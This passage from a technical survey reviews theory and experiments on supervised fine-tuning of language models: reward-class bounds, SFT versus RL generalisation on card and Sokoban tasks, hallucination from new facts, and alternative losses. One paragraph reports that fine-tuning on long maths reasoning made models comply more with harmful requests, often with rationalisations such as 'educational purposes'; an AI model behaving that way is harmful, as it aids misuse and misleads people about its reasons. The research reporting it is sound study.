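This doesn't contradict the guarantee for finite classes. On the smaller board, the hidden row and column and the coin flips on their 199 squares determine a candidate reward, so there are about 2^212 candidates. The larger board has about 2^2,019. The weighted rule makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, so it is sure to reach an average error of 0.25% on the smaller board after about 85,000 demonstrations, and 0.025% on the larger one after about 8.1 million, again roughly a hundred times as many. Hanneke and colleagues point out that some classes with equally complex overlaps need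 only order 1/ε demonstrations. But for text, where a question can have millions of correct answers, a worst-case bound of order 1/ε^ℓ is of no practical use. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that if there is no fixed limit on the number of correct answers, no measure of complexity that depends only on a class's finite subsets can separate the learnable classes from the rest.

### When the reward class is wrong

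With a reward class, the learner no longer needs a policy class that contains the demonstrator, but it does need a reward class that contains the true reward. Otherwise, the weighted rule can do worse than copying. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the strict reward is true but the developer has listed only the lenient one. Both answers then tie on every question, and if the learner breaks ties in favour of answer 1, it is always wrong. The demonstrator gave answer 0 every time, but the rule ignores this pattern and uses only what the demonstrations rule out. Maximum likelihood over policies that share a single parameter would have learned to answer 0 after one demonstration.

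Better tie-breaking would fix that case, but Hanneke and colleagues give another that no learner can solve. A question has three possible answers, and the candidate rewards accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose the correct answers vary, as they might with several markers, so that 2 and 3 are correct on two-thirds of occasions and only 1 is correct on the rest. If the demonstrator picks at random among the correct answers, each answer appears a third of the time, but the best policy gives 2 or 3 and is right two-thirds of the time.

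The demonstrations would be the same if the answers swapped roles and the one to avoid were 2 or 3. The learner cannot tell these three situations apart, so its safest policy is to choose among the three answers at random, which is right five-ninths of the time. Every learner therefore falls short of the best policy by at least one-ninth in one of the situations, however many demonstrations it has.

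### Obstacles for language models

The weighted rule stores a weight for every candidate reward, so a direct implementation needs memory and time proportional to |R|. Even a reward with ten 32-bit parameters has 2^320 possible settings, about 2 × 10^96. The learner must also find the answer with the largest weighted vote among all possible strings. Chakraborty and Ma leave open whether their guarantees still hold if the learner only approximates this search or the weight updates.

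Measuring the size of a reward class by counting parameters causes the same problem as it did for policy classes. For a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, log|R| can be as large as 22 billion, and the bound for perfect demonstrators would fall below 1 only after about 355 billion demonstrations. The approach therefore has a statistical advantage only if the rule for correct answers is much simpler than the demonstrator's behaviour. This is plausible for school maths, where a short mark scheme covers many ways of writing a solution, but less plausible for a request for a moving speech.

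In some tasks, such as writing formal proofs that a program can check, the developer knows the reward exactly, so R has one member and log|R| is zero. According to the theory, the learner then needs no demonstrations, because it can output any proof that the checker accepts. In practice, finding such a proof may take more computation than anyone has, and demonstrations help by narrowing the search. The theorems don't account for this computation, so they leave out much of what a language model gains from worked examples.

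The choice of reward class is also unclear. Pretraining produces a policy, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build a class of rewards from it, or how to use what the model has already learned. They expect simplified versions of their algorithm could be practical. Such a version might train one network to find a reward that separates the model's answers from the demonstrations, train the model to do better under that reward, and repeat. The interactive methods of Swamy, Espinosa-Dice and their colleagues already alternate this way for simulated control tasks. Joshi and colleagues do not test the idea on a language model, and they leave open when, if ever, it would outperform ordinary fine-tuning.

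## How fine-tuned language models do on unseen questions

Researchers test fine-tuned models on two kinds of unseen question. Some come from the same source as the training questions, such as a version of the baker's problem with different numbers. Others come from a different source, such as a game whose rules have changed since training. The finite-class guarantee and Joshi and colleagues' counterexamples assume questions of the first kind, so a model's failure under changed rules neither contradicts the guarantee nor confirms the counterexamples. Tests with changed rules are still informative because they show which policy the model learned when several fit the training data.

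### A card game with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. The training prompts state that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, and the test prompts state that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model follows instructions through city streets. It answers with compass directions in training and with relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right", at test.

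All runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes text and images as input. The researchers fine-tuned it briefly, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives percentage scores under the changed conditions. In the last two rows, the rules stay the same but the visual input changes.

| Task | Change at test | Starting score | After more SFT | After RL |
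|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Names of directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Names of directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Black suits to red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

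Every score fell with more SFT and rose with RL. But RL's gains under the new card values were small, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. The gains also depended on how many times the scoring program checked an answer and let the model try again. In the text version of the game, the gain was 0.48 percentage points with one check and 5.99 with ten. RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the model's answers were too long and unstructured for the program to score, and no run improved. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model they had trained too long with SFT, performance under the new rule did not recover.

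The change of rule can cause this failure even in a tiny, well-specified class. Suppose Π contains only two policies, one that reads the card values from the prompt and one that always counts a face card as 10. They give identical answers to every prompt that states the training rule, so they have the same likelihood after any number of demonstrations. As with the fraction problems earlier, D² does not measure this difference, because it averages only over training questions.

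This is a shift in the question distribution, so more data of the same kind cannot help, although it eventually fixes the failure in the counterexample with strict and lenient rewards.

### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for its cause. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt specified the moves as "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the test prompts specified the numbers 1 to 4 instead, both models scored zero.

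To see what the models had learned, the researchers built a "fake" test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90%. Both models could still play the game, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Llama did the same in the card game, scoring 68% on the fake test and 71% on the ordinary one. Qwen scored only 1% on the fake card test, so ignoring the instruction does not explain its trouble with new card values.

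Lin and colleagues then changed the training data and kept the ordinary log-loss. In one version, they varied the prompts by choosing random words for the four Sokoban moves in each prompt and giving face cards various values in the card prompts. A policy that always writes "up" gives most of these demonstrated answers a very low probability, so maximum likelihood rules it out. In another version, the demonstrations included written reasoning before the answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, for Qwen first and Llama second.

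| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Cards, original values | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers, fixed prompt | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Bare answers, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 |
| Reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 |
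| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 |

In the last column, which uses the rule from the original card test, varying the prompts barely raised the score, while adding reasoning raised it to 86%. This result doesn't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts probably helped so little because 11, 12 and 13 never appeared as card values in training. Without written reasoning, a model can read the new rule correctly and still be unable to calculate with unfamiliar numbers. When the test hands included cards worth 14 to 19, models trained on answers alone likewise solved at most 4%, while those trained on reasoning solved at least 80%.

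The reasoning rows also bear on which policy training produces when several fit the demonstrations. If the training prompt is fixed, a policy that copies the card values from the prompt has the same likelihood as one that always writes "a jack is 10". In the card game, both models still mostly followed the new values. They were less reliable in Sokoban, where Qwen solved 80% of puzzles with numbered commands but only 22% when the commands were *, &, 1 and M.

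The experiment's design weakens the comparison with RL. Lin and colleagues took the reasoning for SFT from a third model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on each task, and kept only its correct solutions. SFT therefore benefited from what RL had already discovered. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. Llama scored only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after RL, so it had barely learned the game, and its low score with numbered commands is weak evidence about generalisation.

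Fine-tuning with one fixed prompt can make a model less sensitive to how that prompt is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 10,000 pairs of a search query and a passage, with one fixed instruction to judge whether the passage was relevant. He then measured how much ranking quality varied across paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced this variation by 54–71% in the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

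These results are compatible with the Sokoban ones. A model that ignores the instruction does well when the instruction is only paraphrased, because the right answer stays the same, but it fails when a new instruction changes the right answer. Choi did not test whether his models ignored the instruction, and his measure could not have distinguished models that ignored it from models that understood it.

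### Longer training and other subjects

The disagreement extends to larger changes of subject, such as training on maths and testing on programming. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems, using demonstrations with long reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They discarded demonstrations with a wrong final answer, and tested the fine-tuned model on maths, programming, graduate-level science and instruction following.

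After eight passes through the data, the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the science score rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. Several scores fell below the base model's before recovering. Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier reports of poor generalisation came from stopping training before the scores recovered.

They also compared two schedules with the same number of parameter updates: a single pass over all the problems, and eight passes over about an eighth of them. The repeated passes scored 59.9% on science, against 46.8% for the single pass. A single pass leaves the model further from the maximum of the likelihood, and here that apparently mattered more than missing mass, which should favour the single pass because it covers far more distinct questions. Very aggressive training, with 16 passes and a doubled learning rate that never decayed, lowered scores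 on most tests, including maths.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered at least as much. When Ren and colleagues replaced the model-written solutions with short human ones of mixed quality for the same problems, the programming score fell to 20.4%, and even the score on a standard set of maths problems fell from the base model's 77.8% to 74.8%. Imitating a worse demonstrator gives worse answers even when training works perfectly, so these drops have little to do with misspecification or the size of the policy class.

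The effect of model size is the result most relevant to misspecification. With the same data and schedule, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse, even on maths. Ren and colleagues suggest that smaller models copy the length of the demonstrations without learning the reasoning. These experiments do not show whether no setting of the small model's parameters comes close to the demonstrator, or whether such a setting exists and training did not find it.

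Training on maths also changed how the models handled harmful requests, which the data did not contain. Models trained on long reasoning complied more often, and 67.3% of their responses to such requests included a rationalisation, such as that the answer was for educational purposes. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning, and 6.3% for the base model. Going from maths problems to harmful requests is also a shift in the question distribution. The demonstrations did not determine how the models would answer harmful requests, and training made those answers worse while improving answers in science and programming.

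Several design differences help explain why the studies disagree about SFT:

- Chu and colleagues used a fixed prompt and demonstrations without long reasoning. Most of the replies that favour SFT changed at least one of these.
- Some earlier studies trained for only a few passes, used weaker base models, or used solutions of uneven quality.
- RL usually learns from many more answers than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had produced, which greatly narrowed the gap. When they matched the total number of answers sampled, right or wrong, SFT generalised as well as RL. With a careful mixture of data sources in addition, it did better.

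For models that also take images as input, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT data. These results do not show that SFT is generally better. Ren and colleagues found that SFT beat RL on all five reasoning tests with the same model, questions and number of updates, but they did not match total computation, and they warn that RL is sensitive to reward design. The evidence does rule out the strong reading of the slogan, that minimising log-loss inevitably produces a model that only memorises.

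### Facts the model did not know

In the experiments so far, the new questions differed in kind from the training questions. Other researchers have studied how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects the facts it could already recall. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether the model could answer them before fine-tuning. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer under any of several prompts.

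In one study, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of known and unknown facts learned the unknown ones slowly. As it learned them, it became more likely to give false answers about facts it had known before. Later studies found similar effects beyond short factual questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites evidence from long-form writing and from individual claims within general instruction data.

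Maximizing the likelihood doesn't require the model to lose old knowledge. If the network can store all the facts, some policy in the class gives every demonstrated answer and keeps the pretrained model's other answers unchanged. The loss is therefore evidence of how fine-tuning can fail with a very large class, where many policies fit the demonstrations and training produces one that has lost old knowledge. The hallucination theorems don't explain this loss, because they concern facts the model had no way to learn.

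Researchers have proposed more than one mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead treats the problem as forgetting, and separately measures how well the model learns new facts and keeps old ones. Both accounts can be true, since a newly learned name can displace the correct one.

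A common remedy is to remove unknown facts from the training data, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to teach the model those facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduced hallucination. Adding these facts doesn't change the network's size, so limited capacity cannot fully explain the hallucination.

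### Demonstrations that models fail to learn

Real training often falls short of the perfect fit to every demonstration that the counterexamples with very large classes assumed. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the training loss stopped falling, then tested them on the questions they were trained on. Averaged over ten datasets, the models failed to learn 15.3% of the examples.

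The researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question to make the answers easy to mark, with the demonstrated answer and several plausible wrong ones as options. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of its five runs, meaning in none of them. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would have only a 24% chance of getting all five wrong, so a model that fails consistently is probably biased toward a particular wrong option. But the models had trained on free text, and some might have written the demonstrated answer while failing to pick it from a list.

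Xue and colleagues identify five causes and test each by trying a remedy for it. The last column gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, across models and datasets.

| Cause | Remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge that the example presupposes | More pretraining on relevant text | 9.4–14.1 |
| The example contradicts what the base model believes | More pretraining on verified text | 1.6–2.8 |
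| Similar training questions have conflicting answers | Remove errors and put the remaining conflicts in separate batches | 2.5–2.9 |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat examples that the model is losing | 1.2–1.5 |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Add passes until validation stops improving | 1.8–1.9 |

The gains come from different benchmarks, so they do not measure how common each cause is. When knowledge was missing, further pretraining helped a lot, while more passes of fine-tuning helped only slightly. Pretraining changes the network's parameters but not its design, so the policy class stays the same and must already have contained a better policy. Fine-tuning from the original starting point did not reach that policy, which points to a failure of optimisation rather than misspecification.

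If two demonstrators answer the same question differently, the MLE reproduces the frequencies of their answers, as it did with "calculate" and "determine". A multiple-choice test that accepts only one answer can then record a failure even though maximum likelihood has worked as intended. These results show that a converged loss curve doesn't prove that the model has fitted every demonstration, but they don't measure performance on unseen questions or test the theorems about policy classes that are too large.

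### Equal training loss, different models

The most direct evidence on how optimisation affects which policy is learned comes from comparing runs that fit the demonstrations equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on conversations with an assistant. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and compared runs at the same training loss. They tested the models on six tasks that measure general abilities and have little to do with the conversations.

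Fine-tuning lowered the average score on these tasks in every case, and at equal training loss, scores fell further for models trained with higher learning rates. Each model had the same policy class at every learning rate, so the likelihood cannot explain the difference. The starting point and the update size together determined the policy that training reached, as in the earlier example with a shared parameter.

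Rofin and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal features turned away from those of the pretrained model. Doubling the size of an update roughly doubled how far the features turned but less than doubled how much the loss fell. Suppose a small update lowers the loss by 0.010 and turns the features by 0.1 degrees, while one twice as large lowers it by 0.016 and turns them by 0.2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.8 then takes 80 small updates or 50 large ones. If each turn adds to the last, the small updates turn the features by 8 degrees in total and the large ones by 10.

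Rofin and colleagues used a toy model to avoid the complications of language. It had 100 adjustable weights and fewer training examples than weights, so infinitely many settings fit the examples perfectly. They started it from weights suited to one task and trained it on another until the training error was close to zero. The model lost much of what only the first task needed when the updates were large, but kept more of it and fitted the second task just as well when they were small. Here the policies really are tied on the training data, as the maximisers in Joshi and colleagues' counterexample were.

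The language-model result is slightly weaker evidence because two models with the same average loss can give different probabilities to individual demonstrations, so they are not exactly tied. The six tasks also differ from the training conversations, so the results reflect a shift in the question distribution as well as the choice among policies. The results therefore don't show that a low learning rate gives better answers to new questions like those in the training data.

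Pretraining affects the choice too. Earlier work found that longer pretraining can improve a base model but make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of reducing the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. This leaves the model at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so fine-tuning disturbs more of its features. Limited capacity is another possible explanation, since a model that stores more knowledge has less room for new behaviour. But capacity doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it can't explain why fine-tuning at lower rates preserves more at the same loss.

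These findings bear on whether fine-tuning makes only a short edit to a good model, which would shrink the effective policy class. A low learning rate does keep the model closer to where it started, but how close depends on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, and the cosine similarity between its internal activations before and after stayed at 0.96 or higher, where 1 means the same direction. He then used a second network to break the activations down into features that a person can interpret. In a late layer, the similarity of these features fell as low as 0.56, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. Neither figure measures the number of bits needed to describe the edit, which is what the theorem requires.

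## Overconfidence, lost diversity and changes to the loss

Developers often decide when to stop fine-tuning by watching the log-loss on held-out demonstrations, but this loss can rise while the model's answers get better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues saw this with OpenAI's InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The held-out loss started rising after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes still improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. They trained for 16 passes and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

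### Why loss and accuracy can rise together

Suppose a model is tested on ten held-out questions, and the demonstrated answer to each is the only correct one. Early in training, the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5. Later it is nearly certain of its answers to all ten questions, but only eight of them are correct.

| | Probability of the correct answer | Accuracy with one sample | Log-loss | pass@10 |
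|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 on all ten questions | 50% | 0.69 | 99.9% |
| Late | 0.99 on eight, 0.001 on two | 79% | 1.39 | 80% |

The two confident errors each have a loss of 6.9, and together they double the average loss even though the model is right far more often. But the squared Hellinger distance to the demonstrator falls from 0.59 to 0.40.

The loss can also rise when accuracy stays the same. Suppose demonstrators use each of two equally good wordings half the time. A model that moves from an even split to 99% on one wording is still always right, but its held-out loss rises from 0.69 to 2.31. Most answers to InstructGPT's prompts can be worded in many ways, so both effects may have contributed there.

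When only the demonstrated answer is correct, the log-loss has a useful expansion, which Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples are all wrong. The log-loss is therefore a weighted sum of the failure rates for every number of attempts. If this loss rises while single-sample accuracy rises, pass@k must have fallen for some larger k, as pass@10 did in the table. A rising held-out loss may be harmless when a developer shows users one answer, but it may mean worse results when the developer draws many answers and checks them.

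### Longer training and repeated attempts

The same pattern appears in real models. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-base on 12,000 competition maths problems and tested it on 500 others. The demonstrations contained final answers but no reasoning.

| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
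|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

On a single question, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample is correct, so pass@k always rises with p. Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions only across several questions, when the model improves on some and becomes confidently wrong on others. To check for this, Chen and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to its greedy answer. It grew steadily during training, and only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. When a model is confidently wrong, drawing more samples mostly produces the same wrong answer.

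Easy problems made this worse. Early in the first pass, a training step on problems of any difficulty improved the model's coverage of the test questions at 256 samples, but near the end, a step on the easiest problems reduced it.

Chen and colleagues blame a mismatch of objectives, since they regard minimising log-loss as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set. But the expansion above shows that log-loss rewards success at every k, so the two are equivalent only if the model can fit every demonstration perfectly. Overfitting is a better explanation. Once the model has nearly learned the training answers, further epochs lower the training loss by raising its confidence, and this confidence carries over to questions that it gets wrong.

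The decline is also much smaller when the demonstrations include reasoning. Pass@64 then rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and fell only to 60.9% after five. The direct-answer figures probably also overstate the practical problem because many maths answers are short numbers, and thousands of guesses from a spread-out distribution will hit some of them by luck.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose direct coverage optimisation, which replaces the log-loss of a demonstrated answer with

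−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This loss is minus the log-probability of producing the answer at least once in N samples. Its gradient is the log-loss gradient times a factor that shrinks as p, the probability of producing the answer in one sample, grows. For N = 256, the factor is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01, and nearly zero when p is 0.05. Training therefore does little to raise an answer's probability once 256 samples would probably include it.

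The new loss did better than log-loss when the developer drew many samples and worse when the developer drew one. With reasoning, N = 64 and five passes, it raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% and lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on formal proofs, applying the loss to each proof step. With the best setting, the model proved 39.5% of the theorems in one test set, compared with 37.4% for log-loss and 37.0% for another setting of the new loss. Five models trained with different settings together proved 43.6%, while the log-loss model proved 39.5% with the same total number of samples.

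### Less varied answers

A confident model also gives less varied answers when a prompt has no single right answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with example responses. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the responses to one prompt overlap in words and phrases, so lower scores mean more variety.

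On short writing prompts, the base models scored between 8 and 32 and the fine-tuned ones between 36 and 47. On story continuations, overlap roughly doubled for five of the models but fell from 24.9 to 22.3 for Qwen-3-8B. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this drop to the model's earlier post-training, which led it to produce step-by-step reasoning even in a story.

Lower diversity does not necessarily mean that a model fails to match the demonstrator. The quality scores rose for every model on both tests, and a base model's output can be diverse merely because it strays off topic. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare each model's diversity before and after fine-tuning, but do not compare it with the diversity of the people or models that wrote the demonstrations. Their result is therefore compatible with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning data moved diversity toward the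 target's.

They suggest two causes: the model underfits rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets alternatives it learned in pretraining. Focal loss addresses rare patterns by multiplying the log-loss by (1 − p)^γ, which reduces the loss on tokens the model already predicts well. To limit forgetting, they use an earlier method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation).

They prove that GEM has the same gradient as log-loss on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. Suppose the sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the demonstrator chooses "calculate" 75% of the time and "determine" 25%, the sharpened copy matches these frequencies when the model itself gives 63% and 37%. With enough training, GEM is equivalent to using ordinary log-loss and then sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Real fine-tuning stops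 earlier, so the two can differ.

Klypa and Cherednichenko combine both ideas in a loss they call TOFU (tempered focal). It cut overlap on the short prompts to between 16 and 24, but lowered quality by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They also tested three models on three maths benchmarks. Compared with log-loss, TOFU raised coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) in all nine cases, but lowered the average success rate per sample in eight. The trade-off was largest for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where coverage rose from 81.7% to 88.0% and the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

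These gains are only weak evidence for the two proposed causes, because a loss that keeps the distribution flatter would raise diversity no matter what had reduced it.

### How much weight each token gets

Other researchers want the opposite correction, a loss that trusts the model's existing preferences more. The gradient shows what each loss does. If the demonstrated token has probability p and the loss is f(p), a training step raises that token's score (before softmax) in proportion to

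weight = −f′(p) × p × (1 − p)

where f′ is the slope of f. For log-loss the slope is −1/p, so the weight is simply 1 − p, and the least expected tokens get the strongest push. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study the family f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α, whose weight is p^α(1 − p). It approaches log-loss as α goes to zero. At α = 1 the loss is just 1 − p, and an improbable token has hardly any effect.

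Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach the same gradient by starting from reinforcement learning. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an RL update in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the demonstration. The update is divided by the demonstration's probability, so it becomes very large when that probability is small. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels this division by multiplying each token's log-loss by the token's current probability, treated as a constant.

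Their derivation concerns whole answers, but they apply the correction token by token for numerical stability. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10^−48, so weighting by the whole answer's probability would leave almost no training signal. Unlike log-loss, the loss 1 − p summed over tokens does not equal the loss of the whole answer. For example, tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a total loss of 0.8, while the whole answer's loss would be 0.64.

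A token can have a low probability because the model is uncertain about what comes next or because it is confident in a different token. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a loss called DEFT (dynamic entropy fine-tuning). At each position, DEFT sets α to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is near 0 when the model is uncertain and near 1 when it is confident.

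In the table, "undecided" means that 100 tokens each have probability 0.01. In the other columns, one rival token has all the remaining probability. GEM squares the probabilities as above, and focal loss uses γ = 2.

| Loss | p = 0.01, undecided | p = 0.01, confident rival | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GEM | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Focal loss | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
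| Log-loss, ignoring tokens with p below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 − p, or dynamic fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| DEFT | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

GEM and focal loss preserve diversity by reducing the gradient once the demonstrated token is likely. The last three losses reduce the gradient from demonstrated tokens that the model considers improbable, though DEFT does so only when the model assigns high probability to a different token.

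### Where the changed losses win and lose

Li and colleagues argue that the best loss depends on how capable the base model already is at the task. They estimate this roughly by the average probability the model assigns to the training answers' tokens before fine-tuning. The average was 0.76 to 0.81 for two of the models on maths, about 0.5 on medical questions, and about 0.01 on puzzles that involve reading a word whose letters are drawn with keyboard characters.

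In maths, the loss 1 − p beat log-loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 20.2% before training, 22.7% after log-loss and 36.5% after 1 − p. Log-loss reached 38.2% when it ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2, so the improbable tokens account for most of the difference. Wu and colleagues found similar gains with dynamic fine-tuning on all five models they tested, though LLaMA-3.2-3B's average rose only from 3.2% to 4.7%.

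Part of this gain may come from sharper sampling rather than better reasoning. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which draws improbable tokens at the full probability the model assigns them. A loss that favours already likely tokens makes those draws much rarer, and lowering the temperature of a model trained with log loss could have some of the same effect.

Wang and colleagues reran several losses on all three kinds of task. Their comparison includes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), an earlier method that reduces an improbable token's effect on training when the model is confident in a different one. Maths and medicine scores are average accuracy in per cent. Puzzle scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's answer matches the right word.

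| Task | Model | Before | Log-loss | 1 − p | EAFT | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 23.5 | 35.8 | 23.4 | 36.6 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 39.9 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 46.3 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41.9 | 40.4 | 7.7 | 39.2 | 60.2 |

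The loss 1 − p did poorly on the puzzles because it scales each token's log-loss gradient by the token's probability. Nearly every demonstrated token had a probability of about 0.01, so its gradient was about a hundredth of what log-loss would give, and both models ended up worse than before training. In medicine the differences were small, and DEFT beat log-loss on only two of the four models.

With DEFT, the two LLaMA models still gave exactly the right word for only 1.6% and 3.9% of the puzzles, so its puzzle scores look better than they are. For Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches were 0.8% with log-loss, 43.0% with DEFT and 47.7% with EAFT, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero with every loss. These jumps suggest that a run either learns the format or doesn't, so a few runs are weak evidence of which loss is generally better for new material.

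### Requiring every example to meet a standard

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, take the opposite approach and prevent the model from neglecting hard examples. Their method minimises an average loss subject to a constraint on each training example. For safety training, the model must refuse every harmful prompt with at least a set probability and keep refusals of harmless prompts below another threshold, while the average loss keeps it close to a helpful reference model. Each example has its own multiplier, which grows as long as the model violates that example's constraint, so persistently hard examples gain influence during training.

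A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with individual constraints refused all the harmful test prompts and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness. With constraints that applied only on average, the refusal rate was the same but the loss in helpfulness was 9%. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09 with individual constraints and 0.31 with average ones. Individual constraints also reduced the worst violations in choosing software tools and ranking search results, although their average loss in the tool task was no better than with average constraints. These experiments compare ways of imposing constraints, so they do not establish whether the method beats log-loss on ordinary demonstrations.

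### What the theory says about these losses

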